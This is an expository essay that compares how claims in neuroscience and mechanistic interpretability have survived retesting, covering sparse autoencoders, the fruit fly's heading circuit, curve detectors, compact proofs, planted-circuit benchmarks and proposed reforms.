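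The unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activity space. Similarly, two people can describe the same positions on a flat map using different axes, one measuring distance north and east and the other north-east and south-east. The team tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

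This is good evidence that the instability isn't just noise, but it helps less with naming the parts of a network. By the team's measure, the unstable features in GPT-2 spanned about 60% of the available dimensions, a region far too large to have one meaning. The team also says that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable feature.

### Do the features help with anything?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check SAE features against, so several groups tested whether SAEs are useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 datasets to compare probes trained on SAE features with probes trained directly on a model's activity. For each dataset, they let a simulated researcher pick whichever method did best on validation data. The researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and having that option slightly lowered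 the average test score. SAE probes had no average advantage with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for detecting harmful requests, and said it would give SAE research a lower priority. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating the variables a model uses in a task. A method that searches for directions using labelled examples did best, though such searches can also produce false features.

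*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting a concept and for steering a model to write about it. SAEs did worse on both tasks than a simple method that subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. Prompting was the best way to steer.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, think this was partly because of the labels. They chose features by matching them to the tags people put on online forum posts, and tuned the strength of each feature separately. Steering with SAEs then worked nearly as well as a lightweight form of fine-tuning, though still not as well as prompting. This is a reasonable defence of the features, but the comparison is generous to SAEs because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between features and tags, and because their method needs labelled data, which SAEs were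 supposed to make unnecessary.

Another reply is that SAEs might be more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, as Peng and colleagues argued in 2025. If researchers already know which concept they want, they can train a probe for it. For example, Marks and colleagues used SAE features to find and remove bias in a classifier. But Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAEs for finding mislabelled data and misleading patterns in datasets, and simpler methods did about as well once the team had thought to try them. An SAE that prompts researchers to look for something has still helped them, even if a simpler method could then find it.

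### Better designs and what is left of the claim

Some newer SAEs change the unit again. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) replaces single directions with small groups of directions. Its main example is the months of the year, which the open language model Mistral-7B represents as a ring. A standard SAE needs many separate features to cover the ring, for the same reason that it tends to learn "blue square". In the paper's comparison, the main contributors were 12 features in the standard SAE and two groups in the new one. One of those groups contained the whole ring in calendar order. The new design also reduced absorption, but it reconstructed the activity less accurately in matched tests on GPT-2.

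Gerasimov and colleagues kept single directions as the unit of description, but pooled features from several runs and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. This made the features more stable with almost no loss of accuracy, but the method requires training many SAEs first.

Later work has narrowed the claim that Bricken's and Templeton's teams made. SAEs do find many features that people can name and that change a model's output when adjusted. But the features have unexpected exceptions, depend on the size and design of the SAE, and rarely beat simpler methods when the concept is known in advance. A good description is also weaker evidence than it seemed, since SAEs trained on random networks produce features that are about as easy to describe. For the designs tested so far, later work has overturned the stronger hope that an SAE would find a unique and complete list of a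 network's basic units.

Research on face cells held up better through a similar change. The cells exist whether or not anyone has the right theory of them, so neuroscientists could keep recording from them while revising their account of what the cells do. An SAE feature is a product of the analysis, so if it doesn't reappear in the next run, researchers may have nothing left to reinterpret.

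## Which evidence has held up

Later researchers have tested every claim in this table, and most of the claims changed as a result:

| Claim | Main evidence | Outcome | What changed or supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate signals pain | Activity | Overturned | Counts of other tasks that activate it |
| One brain cell stands for one object | Activity | Overturned | Recordings from many cells |
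| Mirror neurons explain how we understand actions | Activity | Narrowed | Studies of what these areas help people do |
| The fusiform face area has a special part in seeing faces | Activity and stimulation | Largely held | Single-cell recordings |
| Speech is located in Broca's area alone | Damage | Overturned | MRI scans of the original brains |
| People need the amygdala to feel fear | Damage | Narrowed | Patients who panicked when short of air |
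| Short-term memory isn't the only way into long-term memory | Damage | Held | The contrast between HM and KF |
| Lesion network mapping finds a network specific to each disease | Damage and brain connections | Overturned | Algebra and null models |
| Animals locate sounds with Jeffress's delay lines | Theory, anatomy and activity | Narrowed | Recordings from mammals |
| Networks use whatever a probe can read | Probes | Overturned | Erasing the information |
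| An Othello network encodes black and white nonlinearly | Probes | Reinterpreted | A probe for "mine" and "yours" |
| An Othello network tracks the board and uses it | Probes and intervention | Held for random games | A second kind of intervention |
| Causal tracing shows where a model stores facts | Patching and editing | Narrowed | Edits that worked in other layers |
| A few BERT neurons store each fact | Ablation and editing | Reinterpreted | The same search applied to grammar |
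| GPT-2 finds the right name by a route through a few types of head | Patching and weights | Held | Other methods and sentences |
| Some heads in that circuit hedge against errors | Patching | Reinterpreted | Tests on ordinary web text |
| Networks do modular addition by the clock method | Weights and ablation | Narrowed | Networks that used other methods |
| Small networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices | Weights and ablation | Reinterpreted | Another reading of the weights |
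| Induction heads continue repeated sequences | Weights and ablation | Held | Newly trained models |
| Induction heads account for most in-context learning | Timing and ablation | Narrowed | Ablations that spared other heads |
| Sparse autoencoders can find a complete, unique list of features | Learned features | Overturned | Larger and retrained autoencoders |

Sixteen of the 21 claims changed, but the table includes only claims that somebody chose to retest, so this is not a revision rate. The count also depends on how the claims are divided, since the two rows for the Othello network could have been one.

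The table is more useful for comparing types of evidence. Claims that relied on activity alone, whether from brain cells, scans or probes, did worst, and all five had to change. Four of the five claims that held up had at least two types of evidence. The fifth, the argument from HM and KF, relies on brain damage alone.

The clock and matrix claims had evidence from both weights and ablations but did not hold up, so combining methods does not guarantee that a claim will last. The claims that held also tended to be more modest. Induction heads do continue repeated sequences, but the much broader claim about their role in in-context learning has not fully held up.

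### The fly's compass

One of the best-supported claims about any brain concerns how a fruit fly keeps track of the direction it is facing. In the 1990s theorists proposed a circuit for this called a ring attractor, mainly to explain cells in rats that fire when the animal faces a particular way. Each neuron in the ring stands for one heading. Neurons with similar headings excite each other and the others inhibit each other, so activity settles into a single bump. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, use a simple version in which

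connection = E × cos(difference in heading) − I

where *E* sets the local excitation and *I* the broad inhibition. If *E* is 3 and *I* is 1, two neurons with the same heading excite each other with a strength of 2, and two with opposite headings inhibit each other with a strength of 4. The bump stays in place when the animal is still, and other neurons push it around the ring when the animal turns.

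In 2015 Seelig and Jayaraman found such a bump in a doughnut-shaped part of the fly's brain. It moved around the doughnut as the fly turned, even in darkness. Imaging couldn't show whether these neurons maintained the bump or only copied it from another circuit.

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, made the neurons sensitive to light and used a laser to create a second bump of activity. As it grew, the original one faded. After they turned the laser off, the new bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly. The neurons therefore take part in maintaining the heading signal.

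The team also tested rival circuits. The bump drifted to neighbouring positions, as it should in a ring attractor. In a simple winner-take-all network, where the most active neurons silence the rest, it should sometimes have vanished and reappeared far away. The team then compared ring attractors with wide and short-range excitation. With wide excitation, moving the bump halfway round the ring should have taken more laser power than moving it a quarter of the way. It took about the same, which favoured short-range excitation.

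*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes neurons that signal the fly's turning speed and shift the bump to match. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, researchers stimulated such neurons, which made the bump jump, and the fly usually turned to compensate. In 40% of trials, the turn brought the bump back to where it had started. In flies without the gene needed for the stimulation to work, the bump rarely jumped.

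Electron microscope images have since shown that the wiring also broadly fits the theory, with some differences. According to *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, the cells that shift the bump also excite their neighbours, whereas in the standard models separate cells provide that excitation.

The fly also seemed to have too few neurons. Theorists expected the bump in a small ring to slip towards a few preferred headings and to miss slow turns. Noorman and colleagues saw no clear sign of either in the flies that kept track of their heading best. They showed mathematically that a ring of *N* neurons can hold any heading if *E* has one of *N* − 3 exact values. For six neurons, these are 12, 4 and 2.4. However, noise or imprecise tuning easily upsets such a ring. This result shows how the fly could manage with so few neurons, but not that it does so this way.

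The evidence for flies doesn't necessarily apply to mammals. Noorman and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured the connections between mammals' heading cells, and different animals can solve the same problem differently, as owls and gerbils do.

### Curve detectors

The closest match in interpretability is a 2020 study by Cammarata and colleagues of about ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They claimed that each neuron detects curves at a particular angle. They generated images that activated the neurons strongly, and examined photographs that activated them weakly or strongly. When they drew artificial curves and rotated them, each neuron's response rose and fell with the angle, and together the neurons covered every angle.

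In 2021 the team traced how earlier layers build the detectors from lines and simpler curves. They then wrote weights by hand to do the same job. The resulting artificial neurons responded much like the originals, and putting them into the classifier restored part of the accuracy it had lost when the team removed the originals.

Building a replacement is a demanding test because a vague explanation doesn't specify weights. Another design might still work equally well. Most of the evidence also comes from one group, so the claim has had less outside scrutiny than GPT-2's circuit for names.

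### Proving what a model will do

Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to prove how well a model performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They found that the attention head attends about 3.4 times as much to each number as to a number smaller by one, then copies what it attends to.

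Running a model on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million) proves its accuracy without an explanation, but an explanation makes the proof shorter. For example, Gross and colleagues showed that they only needed to check sequences with at most three different numbers, because the results for those sequences determine the rest. The proof must use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

| What the proof uses | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
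|---|---|---|
| Every input, no explanation | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The model's separate pathways | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are 99.9% accurate, but the shortest of these proofs guarantees an accuracy far below this. The main difficulty is the small leftover parts of the model that look like noise. They do little harm in practice, but the proof has to cover the case where they all push towards the wrong answer at once. A cruder estimate of one such part lowered the guaranteed accuracy to about 0.0003%.

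Guarantees were better for models that the explanation fitted more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to grade explanations that researchers found by other methods. The grade also has to include the length of the proof, because checking every input gives a perfect guarantee without explaining anything about the model.

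So far this works only for very simple networks. Gross and colleagues' models had no MLPs, and the later proofs guaranteed 95% accuracy for fewer than half of the networks that combine permutations. A proof also wouldn't rule out a different explanation that supports an equally good proof.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also test interpretability methods on a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. These weights are much tidier than trained ones, so recovering the program from them may be too easy a test. InterpBench, from Gupta and colleagues in 2024, instead trains transformers to follow a known circuit, which makes the weights more realistic.

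Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model for their MIB benchmark, planting a circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured how often a method ranked a connection from the circuit above one from outside it. The best method scored 0.81, where guessing should give about 0.5. Patching one connection at a time, the most direct method, scored only 0.28.

Yet on the real GPT-2, the same method found the most faithful circuits by a small margin. A method can evidently produce faithful circuits in one model and fail to recover a known circuit in another. Mueller and colleagues think the method may have done badly there because it was so slow that they gave it fewer examples. The method also misses effects that appear only when several connections change together.

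MIB also tests whether methods can find a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in addition. The methods did no better than chance in Gemma 2 2B and found only faint signs of the carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody built this variable into the models, so either the methods failed or the models don't add that way. Sutter and colleagues found a false carry signal in the same Llama model, which makes the second possibility more likely.

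### Predicting behaviour on new data

If researchers understand a network, they should be able to predict what it will do with unfamiliar inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that may choose a word's gender directly or by using the person's profession as a proxy. Both explanations are reproducible, and researchers can tell them apart only by testing new sentences for which they predict different results.

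Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this with 270 small transformers that judged strings of brackets. The training examples fitted two rules equally well, so a model could check either that there were as many opening as closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. The string "())(" separates the rules because it passes the first but fails the second.

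Some models had attention heads that distinguished the points where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. The team found these heads using only familiar strings, and could predict that models with them would usually apply the nesting rule to new strings. When the team removed the heads' attention patterns, models with one type of head became worse at applying the rule, as expected, but models with the other type became better at it. The second type of head was a good sign that a model had learned the rule, even though it interfered with applying it.

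Ablation on familiar data would have been a poor guide here. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). However, the team needed hundreds of models trained on one simple task to find these patterns, which isn't practical for large language models.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found more support for causal evidence. They predicted whether language models would answer correctly on tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar kinds of input, features that help cause the model's behaviour were better predictors than other features. The two results are compatible because a feature can be a useful sign without being a cause, but causal features seem to be the safer choice when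 the data change.

It is still unclear how well this works for harder reasoning. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) designed a competition in which entrants use a model's internal activity to predict whether it will still solve an olympiad problem after the details change. In a trial on one model, a probe was right 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, but confidence reveals little about how the model reasons.

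### Reforms in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have tried to make their claims more reliable by using larger samples, sharing data and preregistering studies, which means publishing the plan before seeing the results. Samples have grown slowly. Szucs and Ioannidis reported in 2020 that the most cited fMRI experiments from 1990 to 2012 had a median of 12 participants, compared with 23 or 24 for imaging studies in leading journals in 2017 and 2018. Studies that link brain differences to behaviour need thousands.

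The clearest evidence on preregistration comes from psychology. In 2021 Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Journals and authors probably hide fewer failures under this system, although researchers may also choose it for riskier ideas.

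Shared data have helped researchers find mistakes. Eklund's team used public scans to show that fMRI software reported false clusters, and Marek's team needed large shared datasets to show how unreliable small samples were. But nobody seems to have measured whether fewer new claims in neuroscience are now overturned.

### Proposals for interpretability

Interpretability researchers already use some comparable checks, including random-network controls, audits of published claims and MIB's public leaderboards, which score entries on hidden test data. Other proposals are still only advice. Vilas and colleagues want researchers to work out what a system computes, and by what steps, before assigning those steps to its parts. They suggest that doing this for factual recall might have produced a more accurate account of what the MLPs do, and so better predictions about editing.

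Hu and colleagues propose similar principles. Researchers should treat the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis, and check whether the network uses the information they find there. They should then establish what each part does, how the parts depend on each other, and what stays the same in other networks. At every stage they should ask how much the answer depends on how they measured it. Researchers who followed these principles would have caught many of the errors in the table, but this is weak evidence that the principles work, because Hu and colleagues drew them partly from the same cases.

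Eftekharizadeh used a stricter procedure on four models. He chose where to intervene and what would count as success before looking at the final test data, and analysed each test set only once. This is close to preregistration, and it prevents researchers from trying one layer after another until something works. With this procedure and his scrambled-label control, the main claim remained unproven, whereas a looser study would probably have reported success.

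Researchers often watch a score while an experiment runs and stop when it looks good, which makes the usual margin of error too narrow. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) presents a margin that stays valid however often they look. Asiaee tried it on five versions of GPT-2's circuit for names, with 3 to 13 heads. For the largest, 357 tests were enough to certify that restoring its heads recovered at least 95% of the normal behaviour.

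The other four versions also passed at 95%, including the one with three heads, so the certificate can't identify the right circuit. It also applies only to the intervention the researcher chose. In an image classifier, several simplified versions of the network passed at 90% when Asiaee swapped about a tenth of their units between images, but none passed when he swapped half. He acknowledges that his method makes a score reliable without showing that it measures the right thing.

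The most ambitious plan is for continuous public review. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a website where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and corrections, and trace each claim back to its evidence. Much of this already happens on forums and social media, where it is easily lost. The proposal is partly a response to the dispute over how small networks combine permutations. The team recognises that checking small parts of other people's papers currently does little for a researcher's career, so it proposes giving reviewers public credit. It hasn't yet recruited users or tested this incentive.
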